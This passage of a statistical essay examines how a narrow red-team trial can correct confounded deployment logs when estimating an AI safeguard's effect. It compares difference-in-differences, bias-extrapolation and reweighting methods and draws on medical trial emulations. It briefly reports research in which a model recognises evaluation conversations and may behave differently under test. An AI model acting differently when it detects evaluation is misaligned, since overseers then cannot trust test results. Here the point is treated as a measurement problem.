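Kallus and colleagues argue for extrapolating the bias instead of the effect because the effect may be a complicated function of the covariates, which a small trial can't reveal, while the bias may be simple enough to describe with a few coefficients. Their assumption is also weaker than the usual one of no hidden confounding, which is the special case θ = 0. They prove that the estimated effect approaches the true one as both datasets grow, even for people unlike anyone in the trial.

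One condition for that proof, very important for safeguards, is that the trial's covariates vary enough to identify every coefficient in θ. In a trial that covers only chat, the product never varies, so no amount of trial data can show how the bias depends on it. The analyst then has to leave the product out of the correction, which assumes that the bias doesn't depend on the product once the other covariates are taken into account.

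Kallus and colleagues tested the method on data from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Of the 4,218 pupils they used, a random 10% to 50% of those at rural or inner-city schools served as the "trial". They combined the remaining rural and inner-city pupils with pupils from urban and suburban schools, then deleted the better-scoring half of those in small classes to create a confounded dataset. They also hid the type of school from the analysis. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from either dataset alone.

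This is encouraging, but the test favoured the method. The researchers created the confounding by applying the same deletion rule in both kinds of area, so there was little reason to expect the bias to differ much between them. Their other test was a simulation in which the trial covered only the middle of a covariate's range. It also favoured the method, because they chose a setup that made the correction exactly linear.

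### Simulations and a Medicaid study

Degtiar and colleagues let the bias depend on covariates without requiring it to be linear. They estimate the average outcome under each treatment separately, which for a safeguard would mean one rate with it on for everybody and another with it off. For treatment a, they define the bias in the observational data as

b(a, x) = E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x, S = 0] − E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 0].

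The first term is the average outcome among people with covariates x who actually had treatment a. The second is what the average would have been if everyone in the observational data with those covariates had had it. Their *constant conditional bias* assumption is

b(a, x) = b(a, x | overlap),

meaning that the relationship between bias and covariates inside the overlap also holds across the rest of the observational data. For an overall average, it only has to hold on average over the covariates of people in those data. The correction also requires that people with the same covariates would have the same average outcomes inside and outside the trial. Without that, the trial can't reveal the bias even in the overlap.

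Degtiar and colleagues call the constant-bias assumption untestable and say it could fail if a hidden confounder also determined who was in the overlap. For a safeguard, that might happen if staff used customers' private complaints to choose which API accounts to protect but relied on automated flags in chat.

They tested the correction on simulated populations. The main setup had 10,000 people, about a fifth of them randomised, and a strong hidden confounder. The true difference between the two treatments was 3.00, but a simple comparison gave −1.62 in the trial and −0.19 in the observational data, both with the wrong sign. A standard estimator that assumes no hidden confounding produced 95% intervals that never contained the true value in any version of this setup. The corrected estimators' intervals contained it about 95% of the time, except those of a weighting version that used a badly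 wrong model of who entered the trial.

The bias in that setup was constant by design. The researchers also tested a case where the hidden confounder had much more influence outside the overlap, in a way that nobody could have predicted from the data inside it. The corrected estimates became more biased, because the correction could remove only the part of the bias visible in the overlap, but they were still less biased than the standard estimator. However, the extra confounding worked in the same direction as the original confounding, so a partial correction was bound to help. If the bias in the API were −4 instead of +4, the true effect there would be −12. The DiD estimate of −16 would then be off by 4, and the corrected estimate of −20 would be off by 8.

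The correction worked badly when a hidden factor that changed the outcomes or the effect was more common inside the trial than outside it, as persistence could be among paid testers in a red-team trial. It also did badly in small samples. With 2,000 people, 500 of them randomised, all the corrected estimators had larger typical errors than the uncorrected one, even when the regression models were right. They had less bias but too much variance, the same problem seen in the wide interval around −19.2.

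Degtiar and colleagues applied the method to real data from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In New York City, members who don't choose a health plan are assigned one at random. Only 7% of members were assigned this way, and they differed from those who chose. 40% were women, compared with 59% of those who chose, and 9% were eligible for a disability-related benefit, compared with 2%. For each of ten plans, Degtiar and colleagues estimated what average healthcare spending over six months would have been if all members had been in that plan. They used data on 65,591 randomised members and 98,232 who had chosen.

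The researchers estimated each person's probability of being in the randomised group and defined the overlap as the ranges of probability where both groups had enough people. About 60% of this sample was in the overlap. The overlap was thinnest where members who had chosen a plan were most concentrated.

The main corrected estimates were 12.5% to 16.7% higher, in log spending, than those from extrapolating the randomised data alone, and for eight of the ten plans the intervals did not overlap. Both sets of estimates were far from those that assumed no hidden confounding. The researchers concluded that the observational data were substantially confounded even after adjusting for age, neighbourhood, earlier spending and other recorded features. That seems reasonable, since there was plenty of overlap for comparing the two groups. The study can't show that the correction was accurate for the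 other 40%, though, because nobody knows what those members would have spent under random assignment.

### Equal confounding over time

A trial can also be too short. A red-team trial might last a month, while the developer wants to know whether the safeguard still works after six months, when attackers have had time to adapt. The logs cover all six months, but they are confounded.

Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation*, handle this by assuming that the confounding stays the same over time. Let M be the short-term outcome, which both datasets contain, and Y the long-term outcome, which only the observational data contain. They assume that, in the observational data,

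E[M(a) | A = 0] − E[M(a) | A = 1] = E[Y(a) | A = 0] − E[Y(a) | A = 1]

for both a = 0 and a = 1. In words, the untreated and treated groups would differ by the same amount in the short term as in the long term, whether neither group had the treatment or both did. The condition for a = 0 is parallel trends, except that the first measurement now comes after the treatment has started. Ordinary DiD couldn't use such a measurement, because the treatment may already have affected it. The trial solves this by measuring the short-term effect separately.

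The estimate has the same form as before:

long-term effect = long-term difference in the logs − (short-term difference in the logs − short-term effect in the trial).

In chat, the raw difference after the rollout was +6 and the trial's effect was −18, so the confounding was +24. If the raw difference six months into the rollout is +10, the corrected effect is 10 − 24 = −14, and the developer would conclude that the safeguard has weakened but still prevents a good deal of harm.

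Regression to the mean could make that conclusion wrong. If the confounding fell by a tenth each month, it would be about 14.2 by the sixth month, and the effect would be only −4.2.

*Long-term Causal Inference via Modeling Sequential Latent Confounding* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) allows for this kind of change. It assumes that the confounding at each step is the confounding at the previous step multiplied by a factor f(x), which may depend on the covariates but not on time. Equal confounding is the case f(x) = 1. If a two-month trial showed confounding of 24 in the first month and 21.6 in the second, the analyst could estimate f = 0.9 and use it to project the confounding forward. But the effect of a small error in f grows with every month of projection, and a new bypass could change the pattern.

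Chen and colleagues also point out that equal confounding makes sense only if both outcomes are on the same scale. A developer could use harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests at both times, but not successful attacks in the trial and account bans in the logs.

Athey and others proposed an alternative in 2020. It assumes that treated and untreated people with the same covariates and short-term outcome don't differ in other ways that matter for the long-term outcome. Ghassami and colleagues object that this generally rules out any hidden factor that directly affects both who gets the treatment and the long-term outcome. Being a determined attacker who lies low for the first month would be such a factor if staff had protected these attackers' accounts because of private reports.

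### Using the logs only to sharpen the trial

Some recent methods avoid assumptions about the bias by relying less on the logs. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jung and Yang, 2026) uses observational data only to predict outcomes in the trial. It then corrects those predictions with the trial data, so the trial's estimate stays unbiased however confounded the observational data are.

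The correction is the one that a doubly robust estimator makes. An analyst who naively used the logs after the rollout would predict an effect of 30 − 24 = +6 in chat. The trial's rates are 18 and 36, so the predictions are off by −12 with the safeguard on and by +12 with it off. Correcting them gives

6 + (−12 − 12) = −18,

exactly the trial's result. The predictions had the wrong sign on average and did no damage. They help if they are good at telling which requests are likely to end in harm, because the errors that remain then vary less than the raw outcomes, and the trial's estimate becomes more precise.

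Jung and Yang ran simulations with trials of 300 to 3,000 people and observational data on 15,000 people. The mean squared error of their estimate of the average effect was between 0.40 and 1.00 times that of the trial alone. The gain was largest in small trials, and with 3,000 people the ratio was between 0.77 and 1.00. Pooling the two datasets was 8.6 to 184 times worse than using the trial alone.

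The estimator's second component compares the average predicted effect in the two datasets. It requires weights that make the observational data resemble the trial, and errors in those weights can bias the estimate. On its own, this component hardly helped, with errors between 0.95 and 1.07 times those of the trial alone.

The same simulations included a version of the method of Kallus and colleagues, used to estimate how the effect varies with covariates. In the main comparisons, its error was 0.90 to 1.30 times that of a trial-only method, so it often did worse than ignoring the observational data. This is a reason for caution about relying on a linear model of the bias. But Jung and Yang measured accuracy only for the trial's own population, where the trial is already unbiased, and Kallus and colleagues designed their method mainly for people the trial doesn't represent.

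The developer in the running example can combine the two approaches. If predictions from the logs cut the trial's squared error by 40%, its standard error would fall from 3 to about 2.3. Using this more precise trial estimate to correct DiD would narrow the interval around −19.2 to between −23.8 and −14.6. The estimate for chat would need no assumption about the bias in the logs, but the estimate for the API would still depend on the bias being the same there as in chat.

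## Synthesized difference-in-differences

Subtracting 4 from DiD's estimate for the API assumes that DiD's error is the same there as in chat. But protected accounts in the API started at 50 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests, against 40 in chat, and the error may well grow with the level of harm. *Synthesized difference-in-differences* (SDD), which Strobl and Lasko proposed in 2021, allows for this by multiplying the averages that go into DiD by weights chosen using the trial.

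*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) presents a better-known method with almost the same name. It combines DiD with the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison group as a weighted average of untreated units. The combined method doesn't use a trial.

### Reweighting the averages

For requests with covariates x, the logs contain four averages. Let P₁(x) and P₂(x) be the rates of harm among protected accounts before and after the rollout, and U₁(x) and U₂(x) the same rates among unprotected accounts. Plain DiD is

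DiD(x) = [P₂(x) − P₁(x)] − [U₂(x) − U₁(x)].

SDD leaves P₂ alone and puts a weight on each of the other three:

SDD(x) = [P₂(x) − β₁P₁(x)] − [β₂U₂(x) − β₃U₁(x)].

If all three weights are 1, this is DiD.

DiD assumes parallel trends, meaning that protected accounts would have reached a rate of P₁ + U₂ − U₁ without the safeguard. SDD relaxes this assumption by weighting the three terms, so it estimates that rate as β₁P₁ + β₂U₂ − β₃U₁. The two groups can then follow different trends, as long as the same three weights describe the difference for every x.

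This can correct for a simple form of regression to the mean. If a fraction ρ of the earlier gap between the groups would have persisted without the safeguard, then β₁ = β₃ = ρ and β₂ = 1 give the right answer. For the useless safeguard that a developer applied to accounts after an unusually bad month, ρ is 0 and SDD gives 30 − 30 = 0, where DiD gave −20. Developers do choose accounts for their recent misuse, so this correction is useful, but it works only if ρ is the same in every group.

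The relaxed trend assumption still recovers only the effect on protected accounts. To get the effect on everyone, Strobl and Lasko make a stronger assumption, that a single set of weights satisfies

SDD(x) = τ(x)

for every x in the logs, including the groups that the trial excluded. Here τ(x) is the average effect on all users with covariates x, protected or not. The weights therefore have to correct two errors at once: the trends may not be parallel, and the safeguard may affect protected accounts differently from others.

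One set of weights can sometimes serve both purposes fairly well. Suppose trends are parallel, the safeguard removes the same percentage of harm from protected and unprotected accounts within each product, and the developer has protected half of chat accounts and a tenth of API accounts. The average effect is then −10.8 in chat and −11.2 in the API, while DiD gives −14 and −16. If a chat trial showed −10.8, an analyst could match it by setting β₁ to 0.92. The API estimate would then be −12.0, much closer to the true −11.2 than DiD's −16.

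SDD is also a way of modelling DiD's bias. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

DiD(x) − SDD(x) = (β₁ − 1)P₁(x) + (β₂ − 1)U₂(x) − (β₃ − 1)U₁(x).

Synthesized difference-in-differences (SDD) assumes that the bias is a weighted sum of three rates of harm, whereas Kallus and colleagues made it a weighted sum of the covariates. This difference matters when the trial covers only chat, because such a trial can't show how the bias depends on the product. SDD can still give the API its own correction, because the logs contain the API's rates. The accuracy of that correction depends on whether the rates determine the bias in the same way in both products.

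### Fitting the weights to the trial

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Use the trial to estimate the effect for each combination of covariates that it covers.
2. Use the logs to estimate the four averages P₁, P₂, U₁ and U₂ for every combination of covariates.
3. Choose the weights that bring SDD(x) closest to the trial's estimates, then apply them to everyone in the logs.

The third step is a regression with two restrictions. Each weight has to lie between 0 and 3, and a penalty pulls all of them towards 1. In outline, the analyst minimises

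Σ [trial effect(x) − SDD(x)]² + penalty for weights far from 1,

where the sum runs over the people in the trial. When the trial contains little information, the penalty dominates and the result stays close to plain DiD. It is a sensible default if trends are roughly parallel, but a poor one if they aren't.

Strobl and Lasko derive convergence results and prove that, under their assumptions, the estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true effect for everyone as both datasets grow. The assumptions include the usual conditions for a valid trial, and that people with the same covariates respond alike inside and outside it. Because the weights come from the trial, larger logs alone can't make the estimate converge. The same was true when the analyst subtracted a constant bias.

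### One equation for three weights

A trial that covers only chat supplies one equation. With chat's rates from the logs, it is

30 − 40β₁ − 24β₂ + 20β₃ = −18.

Infinitely many sets of weights solve this. The table shows a few of them and the estimate each gives for the API, calculated as 44 − 50β₁ − 40β₂ + 30β₃.

| What the analyst changes | Effect in chat | Effect in the API | Effect on all users |
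|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain DiD) | −14 | −16 | −15.2 |
| β₁ to 1.1 | −18 | −21 | −19.8 |
| β₂ to 7/6 | −18 | −22.7 | −20.8 |
| β₃ to 0.8 | −18 | −22 | −20.4 |
| β₁ and β₃ both to 1.2 | −18 | −20 | −19.2 |
| All three, by as little as possible | −18 | −21.5 | −20.1 |

The weights in the last row, about 1.06, 1.04 and 0.97, have the smallest sum of squared distances from 1. A weak penalty on squared distances would select this row, while a stronger one would not fully match the trial, giving for example −16 in chat and −18.8 in the API. Either way, the software returns a single number, and the data give no reason to prefer it to the others in the table.

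The rows look similar only because they all keep the weights near 1, while the limits of 0 and 3 allow much more variation. Weights of 0, 3 and 1.2 match the trial exactly and give −40 for the API. Weights of 2.7, 0 and 3 also match it exactly but give −1. The effect on all users could therefore be anywhere from −31.2 to −7.8. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) describes a similar problem with weights on comparison groups, where several weightings can satisfy the same equations. Assuming parallel trends in effect selects one of them, and the paper works out which answers remain possible without that selection.

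The trial needs at least three groups with different patterns of harm rates to determine the three weights. A group whose rates are all double another group's does not help determine them, because the left-hand side of its equation is the other group's multiplied by two.

Groups may differ, but not by enough. Suppose the analyst splits chat by earlier flags. The DiD and trial figures below repeat those used earlier for the two groups, and the underlying rates are hypothetical, chosen to match them.

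| | Protected, before → after | Unprotected, before → after | DiD | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with earlier flags | 56 → 40 | 28 → 32 | −20 | −26 |
| Accounts without | 24 → 20 | 12 → 16 | −8 | −10 |

There are now two equations, so the analyst can hold β₃ at 1 and solve for the other two weights. The solution is β₁ = 1.25 and β₂ = 0.75, which gives an API estimate of −18.5. But if the trial had found −25.6 and −10.4 instead of −26 and −10, the weights would have been 1.1 and 1, and the API estimate would have been −21. Changing each group's trial result by 0.4, while keeping the trial's average at −18, moves the API estimate by 2.5.

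No realistic trial is that precise. An error of 1 in the trial's effect for unflagged accounts shifts the API estimate by 5. If the trial's overall standard error is 3 and both groups are equally noisy, the standard error of the API estimate is about 22, before any penalty or limit on the weights. Subtracting a constant bias gave an API estimate with a standard error of about 3. SDD's extra flexibility increases the standard error this much because flagged accounts have higher rates on every measure, so the two equations are nearly multiples of each other. Rates of harm in real logs probably rise and fall together similarly.

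### Counting harmful or safe completions

The SDD estimate also depends on where the outcome's zero lies. Counting safe completions instead of harmful ones should only flip an effect's sign, as it does with DiD, but with SDD it also changes the estimate's size.

In safe completions per 1,000 risky requests, protected chat accounts went from 960 to 970 and the others from 980 to 976, and the trial's effect is +18. If the analyst adjusts only β₁, it has to satisfy

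970 − 960β₁ − 976 + 980 = 18,

so β₁ is about 0.9958. The API estimate is then 956 − 0.9958 × 950 − 960 + 970, or about +20. That corresponds to −20 harmful completions, where the same procedure applied to harmful completions gave −21.

The difference arises because SDD's correction is proportional to the rate it multiplies. Before the rollout, harm among protected accounts was a quarter higher in the API than in chat (50 against 40), so a correction of 4 in chat becomes 5 in the API. Safe completions were almost equally common in both (950 against 960), so their correction is almost the same in both, and SDD gives nearly the same answer as subtracting a constant bias. Counting safe completions instead of harm also weakens the penalty that pulls β₁ towards 1. A correction of 4 then requires β₁ to move by only about 0.004, rather than 0.1, so the penalty hardly restrains it.

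The two counts agree only if β₁ + β₂ − β₃ = 1, because a constant added to every outcome then cancels. An analyst could impose that condition, which would leave only one of the five solutions in the first table, the one that sets β₁ and β₃ to 1.2. Without it, counting harm seems the better choice for a safeguard, since zero harmful completions is a natural starting point, which many medical scales lack, and errors in proportion to harm are plausible.

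### Tests on simulated data

Strobl and Lasko tested SDD on 12,000 simulated datasets, with trials that excluded up to 95% of patients, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy even when the trial excluded most patients. But they generated the data to satisfy the method's key assumption, so the results show that the algorithm can find suitable weights when they exist, not how often they exist.

Their follow-up paper, *Generalizing Clinical Trials with Convex Hulls* (2021), tests SDD under harder conditions. It introduces a rival method, Optimum in Convex Hulls (OCH), and compares it with SDD and others on another 12,000 datasets that satisfy OCH's assumption, then on data that violate it. SDD's assumption generally fails in both sets because SDD always gives P₂ a weight of 1, while the simulated effects usually require a different weight.

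Each dataset had 100 people in the trial and 1,000 outside it. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated effect for people with given covariates.

| Method | OCH's assumption holds: 0% excluded | 95% excluded | OCH's assumption fails: 0% excluded | 95% excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | 0.127 | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.390 |
| Trial alone | 0.151 | 0.362 | 0.293 | 0.743 |
| Observational data alone | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.373 |
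| Linear correction (Kallus and colleagues) | 0.215 | 0.288 | 0.341 | 0.382 |
| Plain DiD | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.874 | 0.898 |
| OCH | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.189 | 0.282 |

SDD did much better than plain DiD throughout, and it lost less accuracy than the trial-only estimate as the trial became more restrictive. But in the last column, it was no better than an estimate from the observational data that ignored confounding.

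The simulation put plain DiD at a disadvantage, so the comparison with it is less impressive than it looks. It drew the relationship between covariates and outcomes at random, separately for each group in each period. The gap between the groups before treatment therefore did little to predict the gap afterwards. Subtracting it mostly added error, which is why DiD did worse than simply comparing the groups after treatment. In deployment logs, by contrast, accounts that were riskier before a rollout will usually still be somewhat riskier afterwards. The simulation also scored every method on the effect for everyone, whereas DiD estimates the effect on treated people.

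"95% excluded" is also a milder restriction than it sounds, because outcomes depended only on the sum of up to ten covariates and the exclusion rule restricted only the first. With ten covariates, the restricted trial still included people with a wide range of sums, and therefore of outcomes, from which to learn the weights. A chat-only trial lacks a comparable range. The simulation closest to a chat-only trial is the one with a single covariate, where excluding people does narrow the range. Across all levels of exclusion in that simulation, SDD's error matched that of the observational data alone when OCH's assumption held (both 0.063) and was higher when the assumption failed (0.111 against 0.080).

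The follow-up also tested OCH with parts removed. At 95% exclusion, removing the limits on its weights doubled its error from 0.061 to 0.123, while removing the pre-treatment data raised it only to 0.065. When OCH's assumption failed, removing the limits reduced the error from 0.189 to 0.147 if the trial excluded nobody, but increased it from 0.282 to 0.354 at 95% exclusion. The limits seem to matter most when the analyst must extrapolate far from a narrow trial, which is also when the analyst has the least information for choosing them.

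### Tests on patients

Both papers also use data from real patients. The true effect is unknown for patients whom a trial excluded, so Strobl and Lasko started from trials with few exclusions, treated the full results as the truth, and removed patients to create a narrow trial and a confounded "observational" dataset. The follow-up describes the procedure.

The first dataset comes from STAR*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression. It contains 388 patients who received either bupropion or one of two other antidepressants, and the outcome is excessive sleepiness at week 6. Doctors often prefer bupropion for sleepy patients, so the researchers made the observational data by removing the patients on bupropion who had no excessive sleepiness (19.3% of the total). They made the narrow trial by removing the 39.8% of patients who used other psychiatric drugs or addictive substances.

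The second test combines 530 adults with schizophrenia-type disorders from the CATIE trial with 62 patients aged up to 19 from the TEOSS trial. The adult trial served as the narrow trial, and the task was to predict how the effects of olanzapine and risperidone on excitement would differ in children. To imitate doctors' preferences, the researchers kept only the excited patients among those on olanzapine and only the calmer patients among those on risperidone. This test resembles the chat-only trial more closely because it requires extrapolating to a group that the trial's rules excluded. Regression on the adult trial alone performed very poorly, with a median squared error of 33.2.

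The 2021 paper also reports state-of-the-art results for SDD on the real data, and the follow-up reports that OCH did better still. This kind of filtering is plausible for safeguards, since a developer who protects accounts after recent misuse also makes treatment depend on the problem it is meant to reduce. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that parallel trends can fail when treatment depends on earlier outcomes, even if treatment is random among people with the same history. Plain DiD was therefore a weak competitor, but it would also be weak for many rollouts.

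The larger problem, which also affected the school test by Kallus and colleagues, is that the researchers chose the confounding themselves and applied one simple rule to everybody. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) also makes confounded data out of a trial, by letting treatment depend on recorded covariates and then ignoring those covariates. Researchers can then check their estimates against a true answer, but the result holds only for the kind of confounding they built in.

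In STAR*D, the same 388 people also supplied the narrow trial, the observational data and the "truth", so chance errors in one reappear in the others and make the estimates look more accurate. In the second test, the effects in children were estimated from at most 62 patients. Strobl and Lasko repeated each analysis on 2,000 random resamples, but this doesn't add patients. The patients in every dataset had agreed to take part in a trial, so neither test covers the differences in effort and persistence that might exist between paid red-teamers and ordinary users.

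### The inventors' doubts

Strobl and Lasko themselves make the most direct criticism of SDD. They write in their follow-up that it "performs unstably in practice" and needs strong restrictions on its weights to be reliably accurate, "calling into question whether the underlying assumption actually holds in practice." Near-duplicate equations, like those for flagged and unflagged accounts, would cause instability even if the assumption were true, so instability alone doesn't refute it, though it does make the assumption very hard to check.

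No one seems to have independently replicated SDD. The public code for the follow-up, *Optimum in Convex Hulls (OCH)*, reproduces its simulations, but repeating the patient tests requires approval from the US National Institute of Mental Health's data archive.

OCH replaces SDD's weights with the claim that doctors notice which patients do well on a drug and prescribe it to more patients like them. Medical records therefore tend to exaggerate how much people improve, so the trial outcome for each treatment should lie between the average outcome before treatment and the recorded outcome after it. Strobl and Lasko give the example of lithium, which observational studies suggested cut suicide attempts by a factor of two to three. They describe the reduction in large blinded trials as much smaller.

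Developers choose accounts for a different reason, and in the running example the assumption fails badly. If half of chat's risky requests come from protected accounts, the average rate before the rollout is 30. Protected accounts also had a rate of 30 afterwards, so OCH puts the rate with the safeguard at exactly 30. Unprotected accounts had a rate of 24 afterwards, so OCH puts the rate without the safeguard between 24 and 30. These estimates imply an effect between 0 and +6, but the trial found rates of 18 with the safeguard and 36 without it, an effect of −18.

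The API estimate would be worse. Before the rollout, when the safeguard covers a tenth of the API's risky requests, the API averages 32 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests. The weights that fit chat best give the API a rate of 32 without the safeguard and anywhere from 32 to 44 with it. OCH would therefore estimate that the safeguard either has no effect in the API or adds up to 12 harmful completions per 1,000.

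## Whether a narrow trial can justify correcting the logs for everyone

Subtracting a constant bias, letting the bias vary with covariates and reweighting DiD's averages are different calculations, but each uses a trial in chat to correct an estimate for the API. The case for doing this has four premises:

1. The trial gives the right effect for the people who took part in it.
2. People with the same covariates respond to the safeguard in the same way in the trial and in deployment.
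3. Where the trial and the logs overlap, the gap between their estimates is confounding in the logs.
4. Outside the overlap, that confounding follows a pattern the analyst already knows. It might be constant, or linear in the covariates, or (in SDD) a weighted sum of rates of harm.

If all four premises are true, the corrected logs give the effect on all users. The first three imply that the gap inside the overlap is the bias in the logs, and the fourth lets the analyst subtract that bias for everyone else. Any error in the result therefore comes from chance or a false premise.

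### Whether the trial is right about its own testers

Randomisation makes this the easiest premise to defend, but any error in the trial carries over in full to the estimate for all users.

Rare harms are the main difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that produces harm on either 1 in 1,000 test prompts or 1 in 2,000, which is the difference a safeguard would make if it halved harm. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only 23%. By the same calculation, a tenfold fall would take about 4,600 prompts without harm. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they aren't if testers keep reusing the same trick.

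Skilled attackers make a trial more informative. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-team campaign would succeed nine times in ten against the riskier system and once in ten against the safer one, so a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the safer system. But a trial made up of expert campaigns measures the safeguard's effect only on such campaigns, so recruiting better attackers makes it harder to argue that the result applies to ordinary users.

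### Whether testers and users respond alike

The usual objection to correcting the logs with a trial is that paid testers try harder than ordinary users. A less obvious problem is that the same covariate may mean different things in the two datasets. *Using the target trial framework for combining information* (Ung, Hernán and Dahabreh, 2026) discusses adding health records to a trial of blood thinners. The trial screened its participants extensively, and the covariates in the records are unlikely to match that screening fully. In an AI safeguard trial, an earlier flag on a professional red-teamer's account may come from previous testing work, while a flag on an ordinary account may come from somebody who wanted the answer. An analyst who matched the two accounts on flags would then be treating people with different motives as comparable.

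The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of standard evaluations. The standard evaluations tested the model's abilities and conduct, so applying the result to tests of misuse is an inference.

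A developer can reduce this problem by taking the trial's requests from real traffic. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, three measures of the model's awareness of being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in production. Replay resolves the objection about the model but not the one about effort, because it leaves out users' reactions.

### Whether the gap is confounding

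In chat, DiD estimated the effect at −14 and the trial estimated it at −18. The correction treats the gap of 4 as confounding, but at least three other causes could produce the same gap. The table gives an invented example of each cause, and in the last three rows the logs have no confounding.

| Cause of the gap in chat | True effect in chat | True effect in the API | Effect on all users |
|---|---|---|---|
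| Confounding, equal in both products | −18 | −20 | −19.2 |
| Measurement: the grader for the logs finds only seven in nine harmful completions | −18 | −20.6 | −19.5 |
| Effort: paid testers are more persistent than users, which enlarges the effect in the trial | −14 | −16 | −15.2 |
| Version: a configuration error turns the classifier off for two in nine protected chat requests | −14 | −16 | −15.2 |

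The analyst sees the same −14, −16 and −18 in every row and reports −19.2 each time. That estimate is nearly right if the cause is the grader, but it overstates the benefit by 4 if the cause is effort or the configuration error. In the last case, the developer would also miss that fixing the error would improve the effect on all users from −15.2 to −16.8.

All of these causes are realistic. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on how testers attack, the threat they imitate, the scoring rule and the sampling, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around their classifiers could create effective jailbreaks, and that sample questions with grading rubrics made red-teamers considerably more efficient.

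Health records can give a very different estimate of a drug's effect than a randomised trial does. The randomised trial KEYNOTE-189 tested adding pembrolizumab, an immune therapy, to chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer. The hazard ratio for death (the death rate with pembrolizumab divided by the rate without it) was 0.49 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.64). *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial* (2024) tried to reproduce this result using American health records from 1,854 patients chosen to resemble the trial's participants. The hazard ratio in the records was 0.95 (0.78 to 1.16), so the drug appeared to have almost no effect on the death rate.

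| Alive after 12 months | Trial | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab and chemotherapy | 69% | 60% |
| Chemotherapy alone | 49% | 58% |

The paper lists confounding as one possible explanation, along with differences in care, inaccurate diagnoses in the records, and crossover, where patients who started on one treatment later received the other. Crossover to pembrolizumab could explain why patients who started on chemotherapy alone did better than in the trial, but not why those who started on pembrolizumab did worse.

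There is some evidence that inaccurate diagnoses mattered. Merola, Campbell and colleagues, in *An Emulation of the KEYNOTE-189 Trial Using Electronic Health Records*, report on the same patients and add an analysis of those whose cancer had already spread at first diagnosis, identified from a linked tumour registry. The result for this subgroup agreed with the trial, but they chose the subgroup after seeing the main result, so the agreement could be luck.

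The gap also depends heavily on the source of the records. For the same comparison, Surovtsova, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Emulation of Landmark Lung Cancer Trials*, got a hazard ratio of 0.59 from a German cancer registry, close to the trial's result. *Oncology trial emulation using real-world electronic health record data* got 0.89 and 1.18 from two American datasets. An analyst who treated the gap in the first American study as a stable property of the treatment would correct other estimates by dividing them by 0.95/0.49, or about 1.94. That would change the German registry's nearly correct 0.59 to 0.30.

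The right correction also depends on which outcome is measured. In the American dataset where the hazard ratio for death was 0.89, the ratio for death or worsening of the cancer was 0.64, fairly close to the trial's 0.52. A correction estimated from one outcome would have been wrong for the other, even with the same patients and doctors.

Such disagreements are common in cancer research. *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* found that only six of ten comparable pairs of trials and emulations agreed. Just one of the 54 emulation studies it reviewed had registered its plan in advance. Researchers who already know the trial's result can unintentionally choose the analysis that reproduces it, so the true rate of agreement may be lower.

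AI developers have better options here than medical researchers because they run both the trial and the deployment. They can use the same classifier version, grader and weeks for both, which rules out two of the rival explanations and leaves effort as the main one.

Analysts can also measure some causes of the gap separately. Williams and colleagues did this for their forecasts of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They first had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. The conversations and the model were the same, so any difference from the real rates came from the replay software. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from an earlier model's deployment, which isolated the effect of changes in traffic. The two errors sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled. With a safeguard, a gap of +4 might likewise consist of +10 from confounding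 and −6 from measurement. An analyst who saw only the total would then apply the wrong correction to the API.

### Three biases that fit the same data

If the first three premises are true, DiD's bias in chat is +4 and is due to confounding. The analyst still needs to know the bias in the API, and the chat trial contains no API requests.

If the trial is right, the rate for protected chat accounts would have risen from 40 to 48 without the safeguard, while the rate for other chat accounts rose from 20 to 24. An analyst can describe the protected accounts' rise in at least two ways, as 4 more than the other accounts' rise or as twice that rise. The two descriptions are equivalent in chat but not in the API, where the rate for the other accounts rose by 10. There, the first implies that the rate for protected accounts would have risen by 14 without the safeguard, and the second implies a rise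 of 20.

The bias in the API may also be unrelated to the bias in chat. Perhaps staff chose chat accounts for long-standing behaviour but API accounts after one bad month. If a fifth of the earlier gap in the API would have disappeared by itself, protected accounts would have reached only 56.

| What would have happened to protected API accounts | Rate without the safeguard | DiD's bias in the API | Effect in the API | Effect on all users |
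|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the rise among other accounts, as in chat | 70 | +10 | −26 | −22.8 |
| A rise 4 larger than among other accounts, as in chat | 64 | +4 | −20 | −19.2 |
| A fifth of the earlier gap disappears | 56 | −4 | −12 | −14.4 |

All three rows match the trial and the logs exactly. A larger chat trial would make the +4 more precise, and more logs would do the same for DiD's −16, but neither would help us choose between the rows. The estimated benefit in the API varies by more than a factor of two depending on which row we choose.

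Every estimate for the API relies on some assumption of this kind. The transported estimate of −15.6 assumes that flags explain all the variation in the effect, and uncorrected DiD assumes a bias of zero. The corrected estimate of −19.2 is therefore no less legitimate than the other two, but this doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

A better reply is that the developer knows how it chose which accounts to protect, whereas medical researchers can only guess at doctors' reasons. If the developer used the same automated rule to choose accounts in both products, the confounding probably works similarly in both. But the bias also depends on how users would have behaved without the safeguard, which the rule doesn't determine. And if the rule used only recorded features, the analyst can adjust for them directly and should have less confounding to extrapolate.

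### Detecting bias and ruling it out

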